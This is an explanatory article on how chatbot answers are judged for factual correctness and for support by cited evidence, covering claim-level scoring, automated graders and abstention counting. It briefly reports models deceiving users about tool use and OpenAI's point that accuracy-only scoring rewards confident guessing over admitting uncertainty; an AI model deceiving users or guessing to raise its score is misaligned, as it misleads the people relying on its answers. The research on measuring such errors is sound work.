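# Measuring whether chatbot answers are correct in ordinary conversations: judging the answer and judging its cited evidence

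## What it means for an answer to be correct and for its evidence to support it

A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write text by training on very large amounts of it. People often ask chatbots for facts, such as when a building opened, how old a singer was when a record came out, or what a medical guideline recommends. The chatbot replies in ordinary sentences and sometimes attaches a quotation or a link. Such an exchange is an information-seeking dialogue, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, define as a conversation meant to answer a user's questions and follow-ups. Each message is a turn. The chatbot's whole answer in one turn is a response, and any quotation, passage or linked page attached to it is its evidence.

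An evaluator can check whether an answer is true or whether the cited evidence supports it. The two checks can give different results, and researchers disagree about which one to rely on.

Often there is no evidence to read because the chatbot did not search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. ChatGPT searched the web in 42,273 of 690,754 exchanges, or about 6%, though the share was rising. That count includes every kind of request, so the share for factual questions may well be higher. How often a chatbot searches also depends heavily on the model. Given the same 1,000 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

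### Why free text is hard to mark

Unlike a multiple-choice test, a free-text response has no answer key, and it usually makes several claims, which are single statements that can be true or false. A long response can contain dozens, as Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Their test, SimpleQA, avoids this problem by asking 4,326 short questions, each written to have one indisputable answer. For example, "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has to be reworded to ask which city, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm both answer it. People don't follow such rules when they ask a chatbot a question. In SimpleQA, a language model, called the grader, compares each response with a reference answer fixed in advance. Even with these precautions, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the items are faulty, in some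 cases because reputable sources disagree. Two well-known websites, for instance, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

Evaluators usually judge longer responses by splitting them into atomic claims, which *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) defines as the smallest self-contained propositions that someone can check against evidence. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and was the tallest structure in the world until 1930" contains two such claims. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a procedure in which a program splits the response, searches the web for each claim and marks it. The same paper argues that a flat list of claims cannot capture order, grouping or coverage. For example, a response could give all the right steps in the wrong order and still pass.

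Splitting responses into claims also produces two rates. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are correct (or incorrect), and the response-level rate is the share of responses that meet some condition, such as containing no error. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 responses of ten claims each, and 95% of the claims are correct. If the errors fall independently, only about 60 responses are free of error. If all 50 errors are in five responses, 95 are free of error. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the share of correct claims was lower in longer responses, mainly because the models ran out of facts they could state reliably.

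Follow-up questions add another difficulty because the meaning of an answer can depend on earlier turns. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then asks "how old was he when it was released?" The system replies that he was 25 years old. Before judging that reply, the rater, the person judging the response, has to restore what it means in context: George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out.

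A chatbot can also repeat a mistake in later turns. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) ran three-turn conversations on deliberately difficult legal, scientific, medical and programming questions. In tasks that called for citations, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later. A study that grades each turn separately will count some of these mistakes more than once.

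### Correct, supported and plausible

A claim is correct if checking it against the world by any reliable means shows it to be true, regardless of what the chatbot cited. In practice, the checker has to rely on some kind of evidence. Glaese and colleagues count a statement as correct, roughly, if common sense or a trustworthy source supports each of its factual claims, and they accept that this excludes some true statements.

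A reference answer is a narrower stand-in for the truth, so grading against it can mark true statements as errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes two instructions for a grader looking for hallucinations, a loose term for false or unfounded statements. Under one, any claim that the reference answer does not support is a hallucination. Under the other, a claim's absence from the reference does not mean that the reference contradicts it. Suppose the reference answer is "1889", and the response adds that Stephen Sauvestre was the Eiffel Tower's architect. The addition is true, but a grader following the first instruction would still mark it as an error.

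A claim is supported if a reader could verify it from the attached evidence. Some studies say "grounded" or "attributable" instead. In Rashkin and colleagues' test, evidence P supports a claim s, restored to its full meaning, if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". The reader may have to do some reasoning. For example, a passage that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that a trilogy runs 558 minutes in total, provided the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave out whether P itself is right.

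Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) use a broader definition of support in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, which presents GopherCite, a system that attaches a word-for-word quotation to its answers. They told raters that the evidence must be enough to convince them that the whole answer is true, and that an answer they know to be false does not count as supported. This definition includes part of the correctness check, so the result depends on what the rater happens to know, whereas the narrower definition keeps the judgments of correctness and support separate.

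Which text counts as evidence also matters. Reddit Answers, a tool that answers questions from comments on the discussion site Reddit, quotes some comments, lists others as sources, and retrieves others that it never shows. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* checks claims against each of the three groups separately. Amani and colleagues also found claims that came from pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited, so a user has no way to check those pages.

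Fan and colleagues check separately whether a cited work exists as described and whether it contains what the chatbot attributes to it. On their research questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking with web search failed the reference check in 6.4% of claims and the content check in 51.6%. These were hard questions about scientific papers, many available mainly as PDF files that the models could not open. Still, a link to a real and relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

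A plausible response is reasonable, on topic and possibly true, but it need not be correct. For example, 1887 is a plausible but incorrect opening year for the Eiffel Tower. A response can also be supported by its evidence without being plausible. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The page it quoted contained this claim, and raters marked the answer as supported. But the answer doesn't explain why the seeds are on the outside, and the raters did not accept it as a plausible reply.

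### The four combinations

Suppose a user asks what year the Eiffel Tower opened. Construction began in January 1887, and the tower opened in May 1889. Here are four replies a chatbot might give, with invented quotations as evidence.

| Response | Attached evidence | Correct? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1889. | "The tower opened to visitors in May 1889." | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1889. | "The tower is 330 metres tall." | Yes | No |
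| It opened in 1887. | "Paris has welcomed visitors up the tower since it opened in 1887." (a mistaken travel page) | No | Yes |
| It opened in 1887. | "Work on the tower began in January 1887." | No | No |

The user who receives "1889" with a sentence about the tower's height has the right year but cannot confirm it from the quotation. When the chatbot quotes the mistaken travel page, it reports its source accurately, and a user who reads the quotation carefully will be more convinced of a false answer. A rater who looks only at the evidence has to pass that reply. Under the instructions of Menick and colleagues, a rater would mark it as unsupported if they knew the right year and as supported if they did not. In the last reply, the source is accurate but gives the year construction started, and a hurried reader may see the matching number and stop checking.

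Limiting a chatbot to approved sources would not prevent cases like the mistaken travel page. Menick and colleagues note that even Wikipedia contains errors and that no approved list would cover every claim of interest. An accurate source can also support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. The page was right about the slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported.

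The table does not cover responses that give no evidence. For example, "It opened in 1889" is correct, but without a citation there is no evidence to judge. A study can leave such responses out or count them as unsupported, and this choice can greatly change the result when a chatbot seldom searches.

### Natural samples and adversarial probing

The verdicts also depend on where the questions come from. A natural sample consists of questions that users ask without trying to make the system fail, or questions made to resemble them. In adversarial probing, the questioner tries to make the system fail. In Glaese and colleagues' version, participants saw a rule the chatbot was supposed to follow and tried to get it to break that rule.

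A sample of ordinary conversations can show roughly how often users encounter errors, while deliberate probing shows whether a chatbot can be led into errors and what kinds it makes. If 40 out of 100 people who try hard to get a chatbot to state a false date succeed, the weakness is real, but 40% is not an estimate of how many ordinary users receive a false date.

OpenAI has tested how much the choice of prompts matters, though for misbehaviour such as deceiving users about the use of tools, not for factual errors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. They used the results to forecast how common each kind of misbehaviour would be after release, and compared these forecasts with ones based on prompts selected because earlier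 models had misbehaved on them. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from the replayed conversations got the direction of change right in 12 of these, and forecasts from the selected prompts in 7, about what chance would give. The sample is small, and the replay method underestimated one behaviour 21-fold. But prompts chosen for past failures don't represent what people usually ask, and this should distort forecasts of factual errors too.

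Samples of natural conversations often miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a sample of one million has roughly a one in ten chance of containing. Finding it takes a deliberate search, and OpenAI presents its replay method as a complement to adversarial testing.

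Some test sets fall between the two. SimpleQA's questions are not tricks, and a curious person might ask any of them, but the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four model responses to it was wrong. Because the questions were selected for difficulty, a SimpleQA score does not estimate how often users get wrong answers. This applies both to the 42.7% that OpenAI's o1-preview scored in 2024 and to the 95.1% that Fan and colleagues cite for GPT-5-thinking with web search.

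### Three positions

One approach is to judge whether the answer is true, because the user asked for the truth. Another is to judge the cited evidence, because a rater can do so with the material at hand and a user can repeat the check. A third is to judge both separately, as Glaese and colleagues did in a small study of their chatbot Sparrow. *ProvenAI* (2026) does something similar automatically. It compares the answer with a reference answer and, independently, compares the titles of the cited documents with a list of expected titles. Matching titles is a looser test than checking support, since the right document may still not contain the claim.

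Much of the disagreement is about how often the verdicts on correctness and support differ. If they nearly always matched, the easier check would be enough. On a set of adversarial questions, Menick and colleagues found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible but only 22.4% truthful. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports a gap in the other direction for the summaries Google places above its search results. Of these, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Part of this gap arises because a summary counted as correct if it got the question asked right, but counted as fully supported only if every claim had backing.

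The positions also differ on who can judge. Checking support can be slow even with the sources in hand. In Fan and colleagues' study, two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to judge ten responses on scientific papers, and they agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. Software is faster but also makes mistakes, so *The Wisdom of the Loudest* uses two automatic checkers and does not treat either's output as the truth.

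The last dispute is over which questions to sample. Webb took the queries from SimpleQA, and a Google spokesperson objected that they do not represent what people search for.

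## The case for judging the answer alone

People act on what a chatbot tells them. When asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, one model replied that there is normally a fee, although users pay nothing. The reply is among 1,913 claims that professional annotators checked for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). Someone who believes the reply may hesitate to call for help, and a link to a source would not make the advice any safer. On this view, the user asked for the truth, so the evaluator should check whether the answer is true.

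Judging the answer also works when the chatbot cites nothing. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT searched the web in about 6% of exchanges, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that many requests from developers who build on its models involve no browsing. An evaluator who checks the answers themselves can rate all of these for truth, which is impossible from cited evidence alone, and can compare a chatbot that cites sources with one that doesn't.

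There is also some evidence that the presence of a citation is a poor guide to whether a sentence is true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, checked short biographies by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. The chatbot had attached citations to 36.0% of the sentences that passed the check and 37.6% of those that failed. This result comes from one early system and covers only whether a citation was present, not whether the cited page supported the sentence, so a rater who opened the links might have learned more.

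### Marking against a reference answer

The simplest way to judge whether a response is true is to compare it with a reference answer, as in SimpleQA. The evaluator marks the response as correct, incorrect or an abstention, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know.

A program can mark a response by comparing its words with those of a reference answer. Under "exact match", a response passes only if it is identical to the reference. A less strict measure, F1, combines the share of the response's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the response. If the reference is "1889" and the response is "It opened in 1889", these shares are 0.25 and 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4. The response is correct, but it fails exact match and gets a low F1 score because it is a full sentence. A language model acting as grader can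 recognise that the sentence gives the right year.

Marking of this kind takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but somebody has to supply the reference answers, since questions from real users don't come with them. Reference answers can also go out of date. Niwa and colleagues worked with 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. The answers to 46% of them can change over time, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has an F1 app, so the researchers recorded a date with each verdict. A reference answer also covers only the point the question writer had in mind, while a typical chatbot response says several other things as well.

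### Splitting a response into claims

FActScore, from 2023, set the pattern for judging a long response claim by claim. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into individual claims, which the paper calls atomic facts, starting from a language model's draft list. Other annotators then looked up each fact in the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request.

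A biography's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported. A system's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding requests it declined. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. "Supported" here means supported by Wikipedia, which the checker chose as the standard and the chatbot had not cited. The verdict is therefore about whether a fact is correct, with Wikipedia as a proxy for the truth.

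Splitting sentences into individual facts matters because sentences are often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A rater who had to pass or fail whole sentences could not record that mix.

Min and colleagues state that the score assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well, though not perfectly. When the researchers rechecked 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, they classed five as subjective, three as annotators' mistakes, one as irrelevant and one as an error in Wikipedia. Another seven could be judged unsupported only by reading whole pages, often because Wikipedia left out something it should have mentioned if it were true. The remaining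 13 contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia.

They also automated the checking with a program that retrieved Wikipedia passages for each fact and asked a language model whether the fact was true. Without the passages, ChatGPT as grader gave InstructGPT's biographies 82.1% and its own 90.1%, far above the human scores. Adding the passages lowered these figures to 47.6% and 65.1%. A smaller model combined with a second statistical test came within two percentage points of the human scores for both systems, even though ChatGPT was better at judging single facts. ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly in the same direction, while the smaller model's largely cancelled out, so a grader can produce a good average even when its individual verdicts are rather unreliable.

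SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024 and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a language model splits the response into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and drops those it considers irrelevant. The model then writes search queries, five per claim by default, and decides whether the results support each claim.

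The wider search helps because a Wikipedia page can omit true facts. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the fact that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page omits this, so FActScore counted it as an error. For *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, three people with full internet access judged 786 facts from similar biographies. FActScore's program matched their majority verdict on 70% of the facts, and SAFE matched it on 84%. But SAFE took about 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per response.

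SAFE came with LongFact, a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Each question asks for a detailed answer about a particular object or a broad concept. SAFE also came with a score that accounts for how much a response tells the user, because a chatbot could otherwise score 100% by making a single correct claim. The evaluator chooses K, the number of correct claims a full answer should contain. If P is the share of the response's claims that are correct, and R is the number of correct claims divided by K, capped at 1, the score is 2PR / (P + R).

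When K = 20, a response with nine correct claims out of ten has P = 0.9 and R = 0.45 and scores 0.60. A response with 24 correct claims out of 30 has P = 0.8 and R = 1 and scores 0.89, even though it contains six errors rather than one. Whether it deserves the higher score depends on whether the user wanted all those details. Song and colleagues point out that the score penalises short answers to questions that need only a short answer.

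The list of claims can distort the result. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and took four overlapping claims from a phrase calling Longwood House one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that someone could verify and reads the neighbouring sentences to work out what each one refers to. Human raters preferred its lists in 93% of 360 comparisons. Newer models seem to split text quite reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One misstated the response, 13 made no sense without their context, and three claims were missing from the lists.

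Giving every claim equal weight is a harder problem. In Niwa and colleagues' data, only a quarter of the claims answered the user's question directly, and nearly two thirds were supplementary. The response about ambulances also correctly gave 119 as the number to call, and a simple average gives that detail as much weight as the mistake about the fee. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) built a test of 6,733 questions with responses. They removed or falsified key information in the responses and changed as little else as possible. Existing scores barely changed. Scores that weight claims by importance did better, although someone then has to decide what is important.

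### Giving the grader web access

SAFE follows a fixed routine, but a current language model can choose its own searches. *SAGE* (Badshah and colleagues, 2026) describes such a grader, which writes a query, summarises the results, checks what is still missing and searches again. The grader doesn't need reference answers, so the researchers could use existing ones to test it. When GPT-3.5 graded its own answers to one set of questions with the help of search, it marked 64% as correct, close to the answers' F1 score of 0.63 against the references. Without search, it marked 81% as correct, according to an earlier version of *SAGE* (2025).

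More recent models still judge claims better when they have sources to read. Niwa and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to label each claim as supported, refuted or undecidable, and scored it from 0 to 1 across the three labels, where random guessing gets about 0.31. It scored 0.56 from memory and 0.71 with extracts from up to ten web pages per claim. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0.59 to 0.71. Even with the extracts, both models' labels often differed from the human verdicts.

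When OpenAI released its GPT-5 family of models in August 2025, it published the full instructions for one grader of this type. The grader was o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the questions came from LongFact and FActScore. The grader first reads the question and response and lists the factual claims. It must ignore fiction, leave out claims unrelated to the question, list repeated claims once and replace each pronoun with the name it stands for. In one example from the instructions, two sentences about Barack Obama yield six claims.

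In the second step, another copy of o3 receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full response. This grader may run up to three searches per claim, and it must mark each claim true, false or unsure and support that judgment with links and extracts. To guard against mistakes in the first step, the grader must not count an error if the evidence contradicts the claim as listed but not the response it came from. When the tested model had no web access, the grader also ignores statements such as "no reliable information is available online", because the model could not check them.

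Using this procedure, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking, the GPT-5 model that reasons before replying, made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without browsing. But o3 was also the grader. If it graded its own answers more leniently than gpt-5-thinking's, the true gap would be wider than reported.

### Questions that belong to a conversation

LongFact and FActScore questions stand alone and ask for many facts, whereas conversation is looser. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied the difference in *DialFact*, a set of 22,245 conversational claims, some written by people and others generated by programs. In one example, a speaker says they have family in Ireland and asks whether the other has been there. "I haven't been but want to!" is a normal reply with nothing to check, while "It is an island in the north Atlantic right?" is just as casual but contains a fact.

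The evaluator has to identify which messages can be checked before judging whether they are correct. DialFact calls a message verifiable if it contains at least one fact that can be checked against Wikipedia, and non-verifiable if it contains only personal opinion or personal information. Small talk would otherwise distort the results, either overstating how often a chatbot gets facts right if it is counted as correct or making a friendly chatbot look dishonest if it is counted as unsupported.

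People often disagree about whether a statement is an opinion or a checkable claim. In Gupta and colleagues' study, agreement between raters was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters had trouble classifying a message that called Guns N' Roses the greatest rock band of all time. The amount of checkable content also varies between kinds of text. Song and colleagues counted 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies, but 0.92 in its replies to prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. A checker tuned on biographies will therefore have to handle far more unverifiable text in ordinary use.

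Other messages, like the reply about George Harrison's age, contain a fact that makes no sense without the earlier turns. Gupta and colleagues' program found the relevant Wikipedia page 60.8% of the time when it searched using only the message, and 75.0% of the time when they added the two preceding turns.

More context can also mislead a grader. Niwa and colleagues first showed graders a claim with the passage that settled it, then added the user's question and the chatbot's whole response. One of the four small Japanese models they tested labelled 54% of the claims as supported before the addition and 93% after it, though it was told to judge only the claim. It seems to have treated the confident text around the claim as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected. Rewriting the claim to stand alone, as OpenAI's first step does, lets a grader search without seeing the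 conversation. However, any mistake in the rewriting carries over into the verdict.

### GPT-5 on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI also graded its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing switched on. A language model with web access looked for factual errors in each response and classed them as major or minor. OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor o3, and gpt-5-main, a faster model, with its predecessor GPT-4o. The first three columns of figures below are OpenAI's, and the last two are calculated from them, as the next part explains.

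| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response (calculated) | Responses with any error, if errors were independent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 | 66% |

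To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge the claims it had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to be right about errors the people had missed.

That conclusion is only partly reassuring. If the people checked an ordinary mix of claims, the grader would have flagged at most about 13% of them, based on the table. Even if people had passed all of those, they would account for only about half of the disagreements. In the rest, people would have doubted claims that the grader accepted. OpenAI may well have included more flagged claims than usual, which would explain the figure, but it does not explain in the system card how it chose them. For now, the differences between models are easier to trust than the exact levels, because the same grader marked all four. Estimating how far its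 mistakes could shift the levels requires statistical correction.

### From wrong claims to wrong responses

For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses had a major error. These rates measure different things, and their closeness is a coincidence.

If 4.5% of claims are incorrect and the average response has 7.2 correct claims, then it has 7.2 / 0.955 = 7.54 claims in total. Of these, 0.34 are incorrect, or about one wrong claim in every three responses. If each claim independently had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, a response with 7.54 claims would have no errors with probability 0.955^7.54 = 0.71. About 29% of responses would then contain at least one error, six times the reported 4.8%.

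Differences in response length have little effect on the expected share, which would fall from 29% to 27% if half the responses had two claims and half had 13.

Most of the gap has to come from severity. The 4.5% includes minor errors, such as a date that is slightly off, while the 4.8% leaves out responses whose only errors are minor. Errors may also cluster in a few responses, but clustering can't explain the gap alone. If every error were major, all 0.34 errors per response would have to fall in 4.8% of the responses. Each of those would need about seven wrong claims, but the average response has only seven or eight claims. At least 0.048 / 0.34 of the errors, or about one in seven, must be major, because each response counted in the 4.8% contains at least one major error.

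Errors probably still cluster to some extent. The clustering appears weak within a single response. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* found a correlation of only about 0.1 between one claim being wrong and the next being wrong, and almost none between claims further apart. But that test compares each claim with the average for its own response, so it doesn't measure whether some questions are harder than others. Min and colleagues found that difficulty varied widely, with ChatGPT's score falling from 80% for the most widely known people to 16% for the most obscure. A user with unusual interests could therefore see several errors in one answer while most users see none.

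Someone who wants to know how often a conversation will seriously mislead them needs the error rate for responses, while someone who copies single facts into a database needs the rate for claims. The two rates can rank models differently. o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o by claims (12.7% incorrect against 12.9%) but slightly worse by responses (22.0% against 20.6%). It made about one more claim per response, so it had more chances to make an error. The two rates can also improve by different amounts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a later comparison on prompts where users had reported errors. The chance that a claim was false fell by 33%, but the chance that a response contained any error fell by only 18%.

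### When the chatbot says it does not know

A model that abstains makes no false claim, but the user gets no answer. How the evaluator counts abstentions can determine which model scores higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models without web access on SimpleQA, whose questions were deliberately hard.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
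| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini ranks two points above gpt-5-thinking-mini on correct answers, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If the evaluator counts only the questions each model tried to answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 46% (22 out of 48) and o4-mini scores 24% (24 out of 99).

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses a fixed penalty. On 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 22 correct answers and 26 wrong ones, while o4-mini gives 24 correct answers and 75 wrong ones. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scores higher if the penalty exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04 of a point, so a user would prefer o4-mini only if they thought being told something false was almost harmless.

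OpenAI argues that rankings based on correct answers alone push developers towards models that guess. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday but names a date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, whereas "I don't know" never earns a point. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty and giving partial credit where uncertainty is appropriate.

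Counting only errors would have the opposite fault, because a chatbot that declined every question would score perfectly. FActScore partly has this problem, since it leaves out abstentions. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests for biographies, and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If each declined request counts as zero, ChatGPT's score drops from 58.3% to 50.0%, InstructGPT's barely changes, and the gap between them shrinks by half. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of facts per response alongside the score, and readers seem to need at least that much.

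### Slow checking and missing evidence

The main objection to judging truth is the cost of checking it. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have one biography checked. Niwa and colleagues had three professionals judge each claim from scratch and paid about $7.50 per claim, or around $85 for an average response of 11.3 claims.

Even people who have web pages to consult sometimes cannot tell whether a claim is true. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had nine or ten pages per claim, all from websites the researchers had approved in advance, and could not decide 29% of the claims. Song and colleagues gave people Google results for 320 claims. The results contradicted only nine claims, under 3%, and were inconclusive for 42%. Separately, they looked at claims that their software had failed to confirm. One was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in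 1868. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. A specialist might have settled the matter, but the software had only short extracts from web pages.

Cost is less of an objection now that software does most of the checking. The checker introduced in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tries Wikipedia first, then runs one Google search for whatever Wikipedia does not support. It agreed with people on 89% of claims, more than SAFE did, and each response cost about seven cents and took about seven minutes to check. *EAVer* (2026) groups claims about the same person or thing and searches only for groups in which the checker is unsure of at least one claim, so it needs far fewer searches than there are claims. FaStFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, also skips searches where the checker is already confident. Skipping searches is risky because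 the checker then relies on its memory, and graders without anything to read have been much too generous in the past.

Human judgement may also be less reliable than it seems. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), LLM graders with checking tools matched the known verdicts on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. People get tired, work under time pressure and tend to overlook errors in confident-sounding text. But LLM graders have weaknesses too. In the same experiments, GPT-4o without tools scored 63% in one set-up and 78% in another, although the two differed only in the prompt and in how the program read the reply.

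None of this settles the claims for which no good evidence turns up, and the evaluator's rule for counting them can affect the error rate more than the chatbot's performance does. Of the 1,738 claims in Niwa and colleagues' data that had a possible verdict, annotators found 250 false and could not decide 559. The error rate is 21% if the undecided claims are left out, 14% if they are all counted as true, and 47% if they are all counted as false. An evaluator can at least publish the undecided share so that readers can see the range.

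A deeper version of the objection is that a checker with web search still reaches its verdict by reading a page and deciding whether it backs the claim. This is the same skill as judging a chatbot's citation, except that the checker picks the page. Picking the page protects the evaluation from a chatbot that cites a mistaken travel site, unless the checker picks the same site.

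## The case for judging the cited evidence

If checking a claim means reading a page and deciding whether it backs the claim, a chatbot that supplies the page saves the rater a lot of work, because the rater doesn't have to search and often doesn't have to know the subject. Someone who has never heard of "Wonderwall Music" can still tell whether a paragraph gives the album's release date and George Harrison's date of birth.

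Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *WebGPT*, when they trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to answer questions with a web browser. They needed people to judge its answers, and found that judging whether an arbitrary claim is true often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Deciding whether a given set of sources supports the claim is much easier. An evaluator can also write clearer instructions for that decision, so raters should agree more often. Users can also check the same sources themselves.

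Later studies support much of this. With practice, the raters in Rashkin and colleagues' study took an average of 73 seconds to judge a conversational response against one document. Any two raters agreed on whether the document supported the response 88% to 89% of the time. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), raters earned $1.00 for each response with citations and took about four minutes to judge every sentence and citation in it. Min and colleagues' check against Wikipedia cost about $4 per biography, though the tasks differ in length and detail.

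Judging the cited evidence has less of an advantage when the evidence is longer. Rashkin and colleagues' raters took 264 seconds to judge a summary against a full news article. This is one reason Menick and colleagues had GopherCite attach a short quotation instead of a link to a whole page.

### Three sets of instructions for raters

Nakano and colleagues' system searches the web, opens pages and copies extracts to keep as references. It then writes an answer from the question and those references. Raters compared two answers to the same question. Under the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each answer's references were, and marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research. Finally, they chose the more useful answer overall, under instructions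 to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, even ahead of whether it addressed the question.

A comparison took about ten minutes, and raters agreed on which answer was better overall 73% of the time. That rate isn't especially high, but it doesn't measure agreement about whether a source backs a claim. For most of the project, raters had to complete the detailed steps in only one comparison out of ten.

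Menick and colleagues asked raters two narrower questions about each answer. The first was "Is the answer a plausible reply to the question?" Raters imagined a conversation and rejected replies that were off topic, incoherent or hard to understand. The second was "Is the answer supported by the accompanying evidence?" Raters read the quotation and the title of its page, and had to say no if they needed anything more to be convinced. When a user asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite named a Saturday in March 1977 and quoted verses that contain no date. The raters marked the answer as plausible but unsupported.

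GopherCite's best versions passed both tests, by majority vote of three raters, on 80% of 115 questions that people had typed into Google and 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Glaese and colleagues later used the same two tests for Sparrow, which passed both 78% of the time.

Menick and colleagues also tested whether the raters were judging the evidence. They paired each Google question with its accepted answer and varied only the passage shown as evidence.

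| Evidence shown with the accepted answer | Supported and plausible |
|---|---|
| Paragraph that a person had picked out | 83.5% |
| Sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the same Wikipedia article | 19.1% |
| Random sentence from the same article | 3.5% |

The answers were equally good in every row, so the raters didn't pass a response just because it sounded right. In the same table, nearly all the accepted answers fail when paired with a random sentence, so the score is a weak measure of whether an answer is true when the evidence is poor.

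Rashkin and colleagues' method, Attributable to Identified Sources, adds a step before the rater checks whether the source supports the response. The rater sees the conversation and the response, but not the source, and decides whether all the information in the response is understandable. If a user asks how old George Harrison was and the system replies "it was 25", the rater should stop at this step because the reply is too unclear to judge. Raters who can see the source tend to use it to fill in what the response left out, so Rashkin and colleagues considered it crucial to hide the source at this stage.

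If the response is understandable, the rater sees the source and applies the "According to P, s" test to the whole response. The response fails if it is misleadingly worded, omits important context or changes even a slight detail. Five people judged each response, and the majority verdict was used.

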